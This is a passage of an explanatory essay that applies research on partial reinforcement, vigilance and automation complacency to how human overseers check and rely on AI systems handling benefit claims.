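Now suppose that it pays only 1 point from this tenth trial onwards. On the eleventh trial she includes a fourth memory, and the average falls to 9. On the twelfth it falls to 7.4, and she switches. She would stay for about five trials if the alternative paid 5 points, and for about 30 if it paid 2.

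A student who had always received 9 points would have no memory of two low outcomes in a row. She would choose the promoted button once more, guess on the next two trials and then leave, whichever of the three alternatives she had. In this example, partial reward makes a large difference to persistence when the alternative gives 2 points, but no real difference when it gives 8.

The model also explains the losses during training. There are 16 possible runs of four outcomes, so in 100 trials a student sees each one about six times. If the alternative is worth 8 points, the promoted button looks better only when at least three of the six remembered outcomes gave 17 points. That happens about two times in three, close to the 68 percent observed, although the match is partly luck because students have fewer memories early on. If the alternative is worth 2 points, one 17 among the six is enough.

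Contingent sampling, like Capaldi's theory, relies on memories of success after failure, but it assumes the person compares them with the other options. Hochman and Erev also tried a model that keeps a running estimate of each button's value, and it fitted the first experiment slightly better. But it predicted that partial reward would have no advantage in the second experiment, whereas contingent sampling correctly predicted an advantage when the alternative gave 2 points. Both predictions used settings from the first experiment, so the test was fair, but it doesn't establish that students consciously recall matching runs.

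### Pressing buttons for points

*Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance* (Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with five adults. Each sat at a table with three large coloured buttons, only one of which earned points. On one visit, every press of that button earned points. On another, a press earned points only after a wait that averaged ten seconds. Each visit began with ten two-minute sessions in which points could be earned, followed by 20 sessions in which no button earned points.

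As expected, four of the five people persisted more with the previously rewarded button after partial reward than after constant reward, relative to how fast they had been pressing it before. The fifth showed hardly any difference. The effect disappears if one counts presses of all three buttons. By that measure, one person persisted more after partial reward, one persisted more after constant reward, and three were about the same.

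People who had earned points for every press kept pressing when the points ended, but they switched to buttons that had never earned points. One participant pressed one of these buttons almost exclusively and explained afterwards that they liked its colour.

Constant reward therefore made people quicker to abandon a particular button but not much quicker to give up on the task. An overseer could likewise stop consulting a failing AI system but keep working on the claim by phoning the claimant.

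The experiment can't separate the regularity of reward from its frequency. One participant collected points about 42 times a minute under constant reward and about four times a minute under partial reward. Under both momentum theory and rate estimation, that difference in frequency is large in itself.

*Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports a similar trade-off in children, who learned faster and more strongly under constant reward but persisted for longer after partial reward. It suggests that parents should reward a new behaviour every time at first, then gradually less often, but the evidence it cites for this sequence comes from animals, including snails.

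### One person on two schedules

In 2013 MacDonald and colleagues found the reverse of the usual effect in four autistic children whose problem behaviour got a response from other people. For five minutes of each session the behaviour got that response either every time or only sometimes, and for the next five it got none. The two schedules alternated from session to session. All four children kept up the behaviour longer after constant reinforcement. An earlier clinical study, which Behaviorist Book Club summarises, also tested each person on both schedules and found that extinction took the same time after either.

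Experiencing both schedules may change the result. In one experiment, rats pressed two bars, one that gave food for every press and one that gave food for only some presses. When the food stopped and both bars were available, the rats pressed the bar that had always given food more often. Other groups of rats had the same schedule on both bars, and comparisons between those groups showed the usual effect. When people pressed buttons, comparisons between people also showed the usual effect, while comparisons within each person showed a small but reliable reversal.

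Hochman and Erev note that most laboratory experiments comparing schedules within the same individual had not found the usual effect. This isn't a firm rule, since Rescorla found the effect in pigeons that met both kinds of signal in one session, and Mohamed's participants each went through both schedules. But Mohamed's participants did so on visits at least five days apart, with different colours each time, so what they learned on one schedule may not have carried over much to the other.

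One plausible explanation is that a rat values each lever separately, while its experience of failure affects everything it does in the box. A rat with two partly rewarded levers is used to failure and a rat with two constantly rewarded levers is not, so the first rat persists longer. A rat with one of each is used to failure whichever lever it presses. Its levers then differ only in value, so it favors the one that was always rewarded.

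The reversal disappeared when experimenters gave rats larger rewards, although one might expect a larger reward to increase the difference in value. The experimenters had predicted the disappearance from earlier comparisons between groups. Large constant rewards also tend to speed up extinction, which fits this result.

*Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (Costa, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared large with small rewards, and frequent with infrequent ones, in the same people. Students clicked a mouse for money or snacks while the colour of an on-screen button showed which conditions applied. The experimenters then replaced the mouse with a spring-loaded button that took roughly the force needed to lift seven kilograms, about 70 times as much as the mouse.

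Most students pressed more slowly with the stiff button. How much they slowed did not differ systematically between a colour that had brought 5 cents and one that had brought 100 cents. But when four of the students got rewards about every 10 seconds under one colour and every 100 seconds under another, their pressing generally slowed less under the colour with frequent rewards.

There were only seven participants in all. Rewards continued throughout, so this was a disruption rather than extinction, and momentum theory predicts that frequent reward makes behaviour more persistent under this kind of disruption. By analogy, an overseer who has often had usable answers from an AI system might keep using it if it became slow or awkward, even if they would quickly stop once its answers became useless.

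Many overseers will be on two reinforcement schedules because they have AI help with some tasks and not with others. For example, someone might use AI for housing claims but work through disability claims alone, often hitting dead ends before finding an answer. If that experience carries over to housing claims, they should persist with a difficult one when the AI is unavailable, perhaps for longer than a colleague who has AI help with everything.

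An employer who compares one overseer's persistence on housing claims with their persistence on disability claims could therefore find no difference, or a reversed one, even if AI help had changed how the overseer approaches both. Comparing overseers with different histories would be more informative, as long as the employer hadn't given AI help to the people who were already struggling.

### Two failures to find the effect in mice

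In one of the extinction experiments in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (2025), some mice heard a sound that lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sugar pellet. Others heard a sound that lasted ten seconds on average and ended with a pellet half the time, so both groups got one pellet per 20 seconds of sound on average. When the pellets stopped, the two groups stopped looking for food during the sound at about the same speed. Another experiment, in which each mouse was trained on both schedules, gave the same result.

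The mice had learned the difference between the schedules. In the seconds after a sound ended without a pellet, they searched the food hopper more if that sound had always brought a pellet before. The evidence that the schedule made no difference to extinction is modest, because the data were only two or three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Rats have shown the effect in similar experiments, and mice running down an alley for food have shown it when the experimenters did not match the rate of reward.

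This leaves the effect intact when partial reward also means fewer rewards per hour. That is the case most relevant to work, because an AI system that gives a usable answer only half the time does not normally answer twice as fast.

In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, also from 2025, Cazares reported a longer series of failures to find the effect. Mice heard tones that ended in a mild shock, either every time or only sometimes, and Cazares measured how much of each later tone they spent frozen. He varied the length of the tone, the strength of the shock and the amount of training, and in one experiment only a tenth of the tones ended in a shock. He also inserted 20 harmless tones between two days of training. None of these changes made fear fade more slowly after partial reinforcement, and the harmless tones reduced freezing instead of prolonging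 it.

Cazares points out that experiments on human fear consistently find the effect. Earlier rodent experiments that found it clearly had often spread training over more days, with one trial per day. He also suggests that freezing may be too fixed a defence against predators to depend much on the schedule. His results are a good reason not to expect the effect in every response of every species, but they have little bearing on behaviour that earns a reward, because the mice in both papers received food or shocks whatever they did.

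### When someone can say that the rules have changed

People, unlike mice, can be told that there will be no more rewards, but Hochman and Erev gave their students no information about the payoffs. Mohamed and colleagues told participants that pressing the buttons "will sometimes result in point gain", and used the same script before both visits. Even participants who were about to earn points for every press therefore had reason to expect some failures, which could have reduced the difference between the schedules.

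The script also said that participants could stop at any time. Most were still pressing at a fair rate at the end of most extinction phases, after up to 40 minutes without a point. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that people may follow rules of their own, or do what they think the experimenter wants. In interviews afterwards, three of the five described a rule they had made up, such as pressing the buttons in a particular order.

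They based their experiment on an earlier one by Saini and colleagues, in which pressing did not decline over ten sessions without points. Saini's participants might have been more reluctant to stop because four experimenters were in the room with each of them, compared with one in the new experiment. But they had also seen one button stop giving points and another start, so they had a good reason to keep trying all three.

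The effect of announcing that rewards have ended depends on why partial reward makes people persist. If the discrimination theory that Baum and Bell discuss in *Resistance to extinction versus extinction as discrimination* (2021) is right, a clear and believable announcement should remove most of the extra persistence, since people would not have to infer the change from a run of failures. If people persist because they have learned to carry on while frustrated, an announcement should reduce persistence less. A simple test would be to tell half of the participants on each schedule when the points have ended.

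For now, the effect is most likely in an adult when the rewards end without notice and an occasional failure would have seemed normal. The person must have practised enough to expect success, and must have experienced failures while trying. They must also lose little by carrying on instead of taking the alternative. In Hochman and Erev's experiment with an alternative worth 8 points, the effect was only three extra choices in a hundred, even when the change was unannounced.

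An overseer who learns that the AI system will be offline until Thursday has no reason to keep sending it requests, regardless of how reliable it used to be. But if the system's answers get worse and no one announces it, an overseer used to occasional bad answers may mistake the first few for the usual errors. A standing notice that "answers may contain errors" would not help much, since the overseer saw the same notice when the answers were good.

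## Checking when the AI is almost never wrong

Research at the United States Naval Research Laboratory gives some support to the assumption that finding an error rewards checking. In the 1950s, radar operators watched a screen for hours in case an enemy submarine appeared, and James Holland, a psychologist at the laboratory, wanted to know how to keep them looking. His idea was that spotting a signal reinforces looking, much as food reinforces pressing a lever (Critchfield, Greer and colleagues, 2018, *Role Model for Pursuing an Expansive Science of Behavior*). If so, the timing of the signals should control how often people look.

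### Holland's dial in the dark

To count looks, Holland seated Navy enlisted men in a dark room where they could see a dial only by pressing a key, which lit it for a moment. If the pointer had moved, the man pressed a second key to report it and reset the pointer. Holland told the men to catch as many movements as they could and to reset the pointer quickly, but he didn't tell them when it would move. They spent four to eight hours on each schedule.

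On a fixed-interval schedule, the pointer moved a set time after the last report. On a variable-interval schedule, the wait varied around an average. *Effects of Signal Patterning upon Vigilance Performance and Physiological Responses* (Andreassi and Huntley, 1967) reports that on the fixed-interval schedule, the men stopped looking for a while after each signal, then looked more and more often as the next came due. On the variable-interval schedule, they looked at a steady rate. Pigeons that peck for food on the same two schedules produce very similar records.

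The men had no reason to look except to find signals, and their pattern of looking closely matched the pattern of signals. This is good evidence that finding something can act as a reinforcer, at least for people who have been ordered to find things.

John Nevin, who later developed momentum theory, recalls a similar experience from a night watch between New Zealand and Panama. With nothing in sight, he looked out less and less over two or three hours. Then a bright light appeared dead ahead. He grabbed his binoculars and saw that it was the rising moon, but he was fully alert again. Nevin takes this as an example of how finding something reinforces looking, though fright might equally explain why he became alert.

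In Holland's task, the pointer stayed where it was until the man found it, so a man who looked half as often would still find most of the signals, only later. But an overseer who accepts a wrong decision without reading it usually gets no second chance to catch it. An overseer who checks twice as many outputs can expect to find twice as many errors, which makes overseeing more like a ratio schedule than an interval one.

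### Several dials at once

People don't usually have to press a key to light a dial before they can look at it, so Schroeder and Holland recorded eye movements instead. They found that schedules of signals could control these too. In one experiment, people watched four dials, two on the left and two on the right, while the needles on each side moved on separate schedules. The viewers divided their looks between the sides in much the same way that pigeons divide their pecks between two keys.

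The psychologist Richard Herrnstein had described the pigeons' behaviour with what became the matching law. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates of two behaviours, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates of reward they bring, then

*B*₁/(*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂)

Under the matching law, if three-quarters of the signals come from the left, about three-quarters of the looks should go there. This would be sensible for an overseer of two AI systems, since the system that makes more mistakes would get more checks. It is a problem when the alternative to checking is other work. Suppose an overseer also writes letters to claimants, and finishes 99 letters for every error found. If finishing a letter and finding an error are equally rewarding, the law predicts that one percent of the overseer's effort will go to checking. On ratio schedules checking could get even less, because animals tend to settle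 entirely on the better option.

People don't always learn to tell several schedules apart on their own. In Frazier's (1969) *Control of human vigilance by concurrent schedules*, 24 people watched displays of several meters for ten one-hour sessions, with a different schedule for each meter. One group looked at each meter in the pattern typical of its schedule. The other group, which had a variable-interval meter in place of the first group's fixed-ratio one, tended to watch all three meters in the same way. Two more people learned to treat those three meters differently over 64 sessions, after the experimenters explained the schedules and gave them early feedback on their detections. An overseer of several AI systems may likewise need someone to explain which one makes the mistakes.

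### How often a check finds something

A check finds an error with probability *e* × *d*, the AI's error rate times the chance that a check catches an error. On average, then, the overseer has to make

1/(*e* × *d*)

checks for each error found. If the AI is wrong on 0.5 percent of outputs and a check catches 80 percent of errors, that is 1/(0.005 × 0.8), or 250 checks. The table keeps *d* at 80 percent and assumes that each check takes three minutes.

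| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Checks per error found | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | About 38 minutes |
| 2% | 62.5 | Just over 3 hours |
| 0.5% | 250 | 12.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | 62.5 hours |

These are averages, and individual results vary by chance. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, an overseer who makes 50 checks a day has an 82 percent chance of finding no errors on a given day and a 37 percent chance of finding none in a five-day week. A conscientious overseer could therefore easily report the same results for a week as one who has stopped looking.

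The catch rate *d* may not stay at 80 percent either. The psychologist C. H. Baker described a vicious circle in which a person who misses a signal concludes that signals are rarer than they are, pays less attention and misses more. If *d* falls by half, the overseer needs 500 checks per error found instead of 250, which makes checking look even less worthwhile.

An overseer who rarely finds errors may keep checking long after the errors end. By the rule from rate estimation, one who stops only after 20 expected finds fail to appear would make another 5,000 checks, though this extrapolates far beyond the pigeon data behind the rule. When finds are rare, the overseer may also check infrequently.

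There is some evidence that rarity itself harms detection. In a 1972 experiment with six-hour watches, people detected signals equally well when 40, 20 or 10 came each hour, but much less well at seven or four. If one decision in 200 is wrong, an overseer who handles 200 decisions in an eight-hour day gets one signal a day.

In another experiment, Jerison and Pickett made the targets about as rare as a good AI system's errors. People watched pairs of movements of a bar of light for 80 minutes and tried to spot the 15 pairs in which the second movement was larger than usual. When these made up 3.7 percent of all pairs, people caught about 90 percent of them. When the experimenters added ordinary pairs until the share fell to 0.6 percent, people caught about 30 percent. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, points out that the added pairs also made the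 pairs come faster, so rarity may not explain the whole drop. An overseer with a growing number of AI outputs to check would face both rare errors and a faster pace.

### Doubts about Holland's account

Researchers on vigilance, the ability to stay attentive during a long watch, were most interested in how detection gets worse as the watch goes on. Holland's men mostly did not show this decline. Riddick notes in *A vigilance-like decrement without vigilance* that detections declined in only one of Holland's experiments, where each signal lasted about a second and a half instead of staying on until the man reported it. Signals in that experiment were always at least 45 seconds apart.

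Riddick gave two pigeons the same sequence of gaps and made food available for only a second at a time. Over a two-hour session, the birds collected a shrinking share of the food, as people catch a shrinking share of signals. A bird could miss food by pecking less or by pecking at the wrong times, during the 45 seconds when no food could come. Riddick tested only two pigeons, but the result shows that a schedule can produce a similar decline in an animal that has no faint signal to detect.

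Reece reviewed the rival theories and judged two the most probable, neither based on reinforcement. In expectancy theory, people use past signals to predict the next one and pay attention accordingly. In arousal theory, a monotonous task makes people less alert. Arousal theory more easily explains why a short rest restores performance, since people find no signals while resting and gain no reason to expect more.

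Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a signal from an ordinary event, from the criterion, which is how sure they must be before reporting a signal. In most of the experiments Reece covers where performance fell, sensitivity held steady during the watch while the criterion rose, so people became less willing to report signals they could still detect. An overseer with the same tendency would notice an odd date in a file and not report it.

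If finding a signal works as a reward, making each find more valuable should improve detection, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment that Reece describes, a correct detection earned some people ten points and others one, and the two groups performed almost identically. However, the only real prize was $25 for the best score over eight days, which most participants had little chance of winning. In another experiment, payoffs had no significant effect on people's criterion for reporting a signal, but the share of events that were signals did. In the 1972 experiment, by contrast, detection depended on the chance of getting an electric shock for missing a signal.

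Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, tested more complex displays. People watched simulated aircraft on a screen for three hours and reported when the letter on one of them changed from G to F. Each change stayed on the screen for 20 seconds, and people caught almost all of them. They got slower over the session, but signals every five minutes slowed them no more reliably than signals every minute. On Holland's account, a fivefold difference in reward should have mattered more. An F is also easy to recognize, whereas a plausible but wrong decision about a benefit claim can go unnoticed even if it stays on the screen for hours.

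### When a machine does the monitoring

In all these experiments, people did the watching themselves. An overseer instead watches a system that is already doing the job, and people in that role tend to get worse at detecting problems, which is called automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how much this can matter.

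Across two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment, participants simultaneously steered by hand to stay on a target, managed the fuel, and monitored a set of gauges over four 30-minute sessions. An automated routine was supposed to catch malfunctions in the gauges, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

The automated routine caught a constant 87.5 percent of malfunctions (14 of every 16) for some people and a constant 56.25 percent (9 of every 16) for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People whose routine stayed at either level caught 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 percent for people whose routine kept switching. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

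In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability was constant.

The gap in detection rates in the main experiment is large enough that the less reliable system and its user together miss fewer malfunctions. Constant automation at 87.5 percent reliability misses 12.5 percent of malfunctions, and if the person catches 33 percent of those, about 8 percent of all malfunctions go undetected. The alternating system misses 28 percent on average, but if the person catches 82 percent of those, only about 5 percent go undetected. This comparison is rough because the 33 percent is an average across constant automation of high and low reliability.

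A more accurate AI system can leave fewer unnoticed errors even if its overseer stops checking. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of outputs, and the overseer checks a share *q* of them and catches a share *d* of the errors in those checked, the share of outputs that are wrong and go unnoticed is *e* × (1 − *q* × *d*). With an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time and an overseer who checks everything and catches 80 percent of errors, 2 percent of outputs are unnoticed errors. With an AI that is wrong 0.5 percent of the time and an overseer who checks nothing, the figure is 0.5 percent. Complacency is still harmful when the few remaining errors are serious, or when the system gets worse and the overseer is no longer checking.

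#### Replications and single failures

In the 1993 experiment the gauges were at the edge of the display, so people might have missed failures because they were looking at the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Six people used automation with a constant reliability of 87.5 percent, and six used automation whose reliability alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant but not when it changed. With groups this small the size of the effect is uncertain, but the position of the gauges evidently wasn't the only reason people missed failures.

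A system that misses one malfunction in eight is unreliable by modern standards. Molloy and Parasuraman later had the automation fail only once in a session. Many people who had other tasks to do missed the failure, and more of them missed it when it came late in the session than when it came early.

May and colleagues also varied reliability in a 1993 study and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even with the least reliable automation, they did worse than people who monitored by hand. The definition of complacency requires this comparison, and the result suggests that having any automation at all makes people worse at monitoring, in addition to the effect of its reliability.

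### Steady reliability is not continuous reinforcement

In Parasuraman's experiment, relying on the automation and checking the gauges were both on partial schedules in every condition. Even the more reliable constant automation missed one malfunction in eight, and most looks at the gauges turned up nothing. The result therefore can't be treated as a case of the partial reinforcement effect, with constant automation as the continuous schedule and changing automation as the partial one. The experimenters also didn't end the rewards and see how long people carried on, as a test of that effect would require.

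One experiment compared automation of constant reliability, set at one of two levels, with automation whose reliability alternated. The alternating automation caught about 72 percent of malfunctions on average, the same as the average of the two constant levels. Having more failures to find overall therefore does not explain why people in the alternating condition did better.

On a simple reward account, people should have watched the less reliable constant automation more closely, because it left three and a half times as many failures for them to find. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constant levels, but their groups were small enough to miss one, and a later replication did find that people did better with the less reliable version. May's results point the same way. Holland's idea therefore holds in a modest form, in which more frequent finds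 support more checking. But a simple count of rewards can't explain why people with the less reliable constant automation caught fewer failures than people with the alternating kind, even though they had more to find.

One possible reason is that participants who have seen the automation switch between good and bad spells two or three times know that the last ten minutes are a poor guide to the next ten. Someone who has watched the automation perform at the same mediocre level for an hour may have decided how much attention it needs and stopped thinking about it.

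An experiment could separate the effects of average reliability and steadiness by varying them independently. To test the extinction prediction, it would also need a group whose automation never failed during training.

The benefit of changing reliability may not extend to very good AI systems. The automation in Parasuraman's study went from missing one malfunction in eight to missing nearly one in two, which is hard to overlook. Suppose an AI system's error rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent after an update. An overseer who makes 50 checks a day and catches 80 percent of errors would find about two errors a week instead of one. Finding two in a week is common enough at the old rate that the overseer would have little reason to suspect a change.

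### Why people stop looking, or look and miss

Complacency probably becomes serious only when people have other work to do, but other work alone doesn't produce it. In the second of Parasuraman's experiments, people did well when they only had to watch the gauges and badly when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The matching law would predict this, since steering gives constant feedback and a gauge gives almost none. But people with alternating automation had the same other tasks and caught most of the failures. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that people had traded performance on one task for performance on another.

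People may also have good reason to look less. If a check costs the overseer *c* and an uncaught error costs *L*, a check is worth making only when *e* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. Rearranged, this means that

*L* > *c*/(*e* × *d*)

If one check in 250 finds an error and each check takes three minutes, finding an error takes an average of 12.5 hours of checking. That time is justified if the error would leave a family without income for a month, but not if someone could put it right in an hour. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed failures alone do not prove complacency, because someone who samples a display at the best possible rate will still miss some. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out that rate and find that people looked at the display less often than that.

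This rational account uses the same 1/(*e* × *d*) as the reward account, so the two are hard to tell apart from how often people check. But if overseers hear that an update has tripled the error rate, the rational account predicts that they will check more right away, while the reward account predicts that they will change only after finding some errors. The rational account also has trouble explaining the results with the less reliable constant automation, which missed seven of 16 malfunctions. Ignoring most of those seems unlikely to have been the best policy unless participants cared far more about steering.

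The rational overseer also weighs only the consequences that they face themselves. If a benefit is wrongly refused, the claimant might lose thousands of pounds while the overseer faces only an awkward email. The overseer could then be checking as often as their own interests require, but too rarely to protect claimants.

The effect of trust is harder to establish. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation, but they warn that large individual differences make its use difficult to predict. In Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), people monitored such systems while flying a simulated aircraft, and those who trusted the systems more tended to monitor them less well. Trust may well make people check less, but people who miss failures also see a system that appears more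 reliable and could reasonably trust it more, so the correlation can't show which came first.

These explanations all concern how often people look, but looking may not be enough. Detection also declines over a long watch when people listen for sounds, which they can't miss by looking away. In an experiment that Reece describes, people watched for a brighter light, listened for a louder tone, or did both with the signals arriving together. Detection got worse in all three conditions, but least when people could both see and hear the signal. Jerison and colleagues had proposed a "blurred" state between alert watching and distraction, in which a person is still observing but takes in less.

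Moving the gauges to the centre of the display also failed to help Singh's participants, which fits this idea. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had recorded where participants looked, because people can easily ignore gauges even in the centre of a display.

An employer who counts how many files an overseer opens, or tracks how long each one stays open, is therefore measuring *q*, the share of outputs that someone checks, but not *d*, the chance that a check catches the error.

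### Checking generative AI

Generative AI may lower *d* in a way that a gauge doesn't. In the 2026 essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that language models produce such fluent and suitably cautious explanations that they seem to have an internal supervisor, which encourages the actual supervisor to relax. A gauge reading outside its normal range looks wrong, but a mistaken summary of a medical history that notes its uncertainties may look better than a correct one.

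Hallsworth expects some overseers to drift into inattention and others to wear themselves out. For the second group, he cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which those who had a lot of overseeing to do reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. This is consistent with the flight simulator results. If an AI is wrong on one output in ten, a careful checker finds an error every 12 or 13 checks, which is often enough to sustain checking and quite possibly enough to be exhausting. But the survey didn't measure how closely people checked or how accurate their AI systems were. A direct test would follow the same overseers as their system improved and record how many outputs they examined and how many errors they caught.

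Another paper that Hallsworth mentions, on a "Human-AI contracting paradox", concludes that paying someone to supervise an AI system costs more as the system becomes more accurate. This could happen if the employer pays a bonus for each error found. Suppose each check takes effort that the overseer values at £1. If the overseer finds an error once in every 12.5 checks, the bonus has to be at least £12.50 to make checking worthwhile. If they find one in every 250, it has to be at least £250. The average payment per check is the same in both cases, since the larger bonus comes less often. But most people would rather have £1 for each check than a one-in-250 chance of £250, so the employer would have to offer more than £250 to persuade them.

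Paying for each check instead would avoid that problem, but the employer would need a way to tell whether the overseer had really looked, such as planting known errors among the AI's outputs.

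## Relying on the AI after it starts to fail

Some AI failures, such as a blank page or a decision about the wrong claimant, are obvious even to an overseer who has stopped checking. If good answers are what reinforce asking the AI, extinction research predicts that once such failures begin, an overseer whose AI was always right will stop using it quickly, while one whose AI was right only some of the time will keep using it for longer. Most people would probably expect overseers to be more patient with an AI that had worked perfectly for years.

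### How many failures in a row

The same prediction follows from weighing evidence, without any theory of conditioning. Suppose the overseer is deciding between two possibilities. Either the AI is still right with chance *p*, as before, or it has stopped working and gets everything wrong. A wrong answer has a chance of 1 − *p* in the first case and is certain in the second, so each one is 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely if the AI has broken down. These factors multiply. If the overseer gives up once the evidence for a breakdown reaches 100 to 1, the number of failures in a row that it takes is

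*n* = ln(100)/ln(1/(1 − *p*))

rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance that the working AI is right (*p*) | Evidence from one failure | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 to 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 to 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 7 |

The differences are larger than those in the animal experiments, where the number of failures would only double from the top row to the bottom row under the *k*/*p* rule.

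The calculation assumes that the overseer knows *p*, notices every failure and treats each answer as independent of the last. Real errors often come in clusters. If the benefits office introduces a new form that the AI misreads, the AI may get ten claims wrong in a row and handle all the others correctly.

The calculation also leaves out how likely a breakdown seemed beforehand. If the overseer thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against a breakdown, evidence favouring one by 100 to 1 still leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against. To reach 100 to 1 in favour, the overseer would need three failures in a row at *p* = 0.99 and 17 at *p* = 0.5. The overseer still needs fewer failures when *p* is higher, but someone who thinks a reliable AI is also less likely to break down would need more evidence of a breakdown, which works against the prediction.

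A partial decline is harder to detect than a breakdown, especially in an AI that was never very good. Suppose its accuracy drops by nine percentage points and the overseer can recognise every error. If it drops from 99 to 90 percent, evidence builds up fast enough, on average, to favour a decline by 100 to 1 after about 32 answers. If it drops from 70 to 61 percent, that takes about 250 answers.

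### The first failure

Studies of how people react to failing machines mostly measure what people think of a machine (trust) rather than what they do with it (reliance). *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on people working with robots, cites a finding that trust falls most sharply after the first failure. This fits the calculation, since a failure is most informative when it interrupts a perfect record. A simpler explanation could also be that trust has the furthest to fall at the start.

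MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes experiments in which the human factors researcher Victor Riley recorded how many people used an automated aid. Among students, 35 percent used it under normal conditions and 50 percent under high workload, and use did not drop after the automation failed. In a follow-on experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Workload may be part of the reason, because a bad aid can seem better than none to someone with too much to do. This would fit Hochman and Erev's finding that students gave up a failing option almost at once when the alternative was good.

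Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked people to bet money on either a robot's next attempt to pick up and place an object or a coin toss. Participants first watched a video of the robot failing, failing and then succeeding, or just succeeding, and then watched two more successes. The successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, and a success straight after a failure had the same effect as a success with no failure before it. No participant had a long history with the robot, so the experiment can't show whether such a history makes people quicker to give up on it.

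### How trust recovers

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, using either automatic controllers or manual control. When a controller developed a fault, the effect on trust spread over several trials. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print the equation that Lee and his supervisor Neville Moray fitted to the operators' ratings. With the constants multiplied out, it is

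*T*ₜ = 0.57*T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.74*F*ₜ + 0.296*F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062*P*ₜ − 0.013*P*ₜ₋₁

Here *T* is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of the fault, from 1 (the controller is 15 percent off the operator's setting) to 4 (35 percent off). The subscripts *t* and *t* − 1 mean the present trial and the one before. Adding earlier trials did not improve the fit.

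If a fault of size 4 lasts for one trial and lowers the plant's performance by 20 points, trust falls by 4.2 points. Trust is 0.9 points below its original level on the next trial and 0.5 points below on the one after. Most of the loss disappears as soon as the fault ends, and the rest fades over several trials.

If the fault continues and performance holds steady, trust falls by 3 points on the first trial and eventually by 4.1. The equation therefore reproduces the first-failure effect, but the drop is the same however reliable the controller used to be. An operator whose controller used to be more reliable also trusts it more on every later trial, though the difference shrinks. The extinction experiments would suggest the opposite, that the operator with the perfect controller should lose trust fastest and end up with less of it.

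This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because an equation of this kind can't give a failure more weight when it follows a perfect record, and the faults in Lee and Moray's study left the controllers at least partly working.

Riley noted that a pilot may switch failed automation off quickly but be slower to switch it back on once it recovers. The robot's successes restored its reputation readily, but the people betting saw those successes even when they had not bet on the robot. Someone who has gone back to manual control may get no chance to see that the automation works again. Similarly, an overseer who has stopped asking an AI for answers may not see that an update has fixed it.

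Lee also found that operators monitored a controller more often when they didn't trust it. An obvious failure could therefore lead an overseer to start checking again and find errors they had been missing. Reliance might then collapse faster than the first failure alone would justify.

### When people expect a machine to be perfect

The *p* in the calculation is the overseer's belief about the AI, which may be only weakly related to the AI's record. This could help explain algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

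Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants in their experiments chose to tie their pay to either an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

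If people expect an algorithm to be right 99 percent of the time and a human forecaster 70 percent, one mistake is enough to discredit the algorithm, but it takes four in a row to discredit the human. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this explanation. They compared people who had seen the algorithm perform with people who hadn't, so their results can't show whether a longer run of correct forecasts would have made people quicker or slower to abandon the algorithm.

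### Generative AI that makes mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A bid succeeded if it was high enough to cover a randomly drawn price, and the bidder paid that price instead of the bid, so the best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth.

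| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool stayed as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People who saw more errors relied on the tool less, but their average bid for the chance to use it fell by only 6 cents, while the value of that chance fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so those who saw only one error may have bid low because they doubted their own skill.

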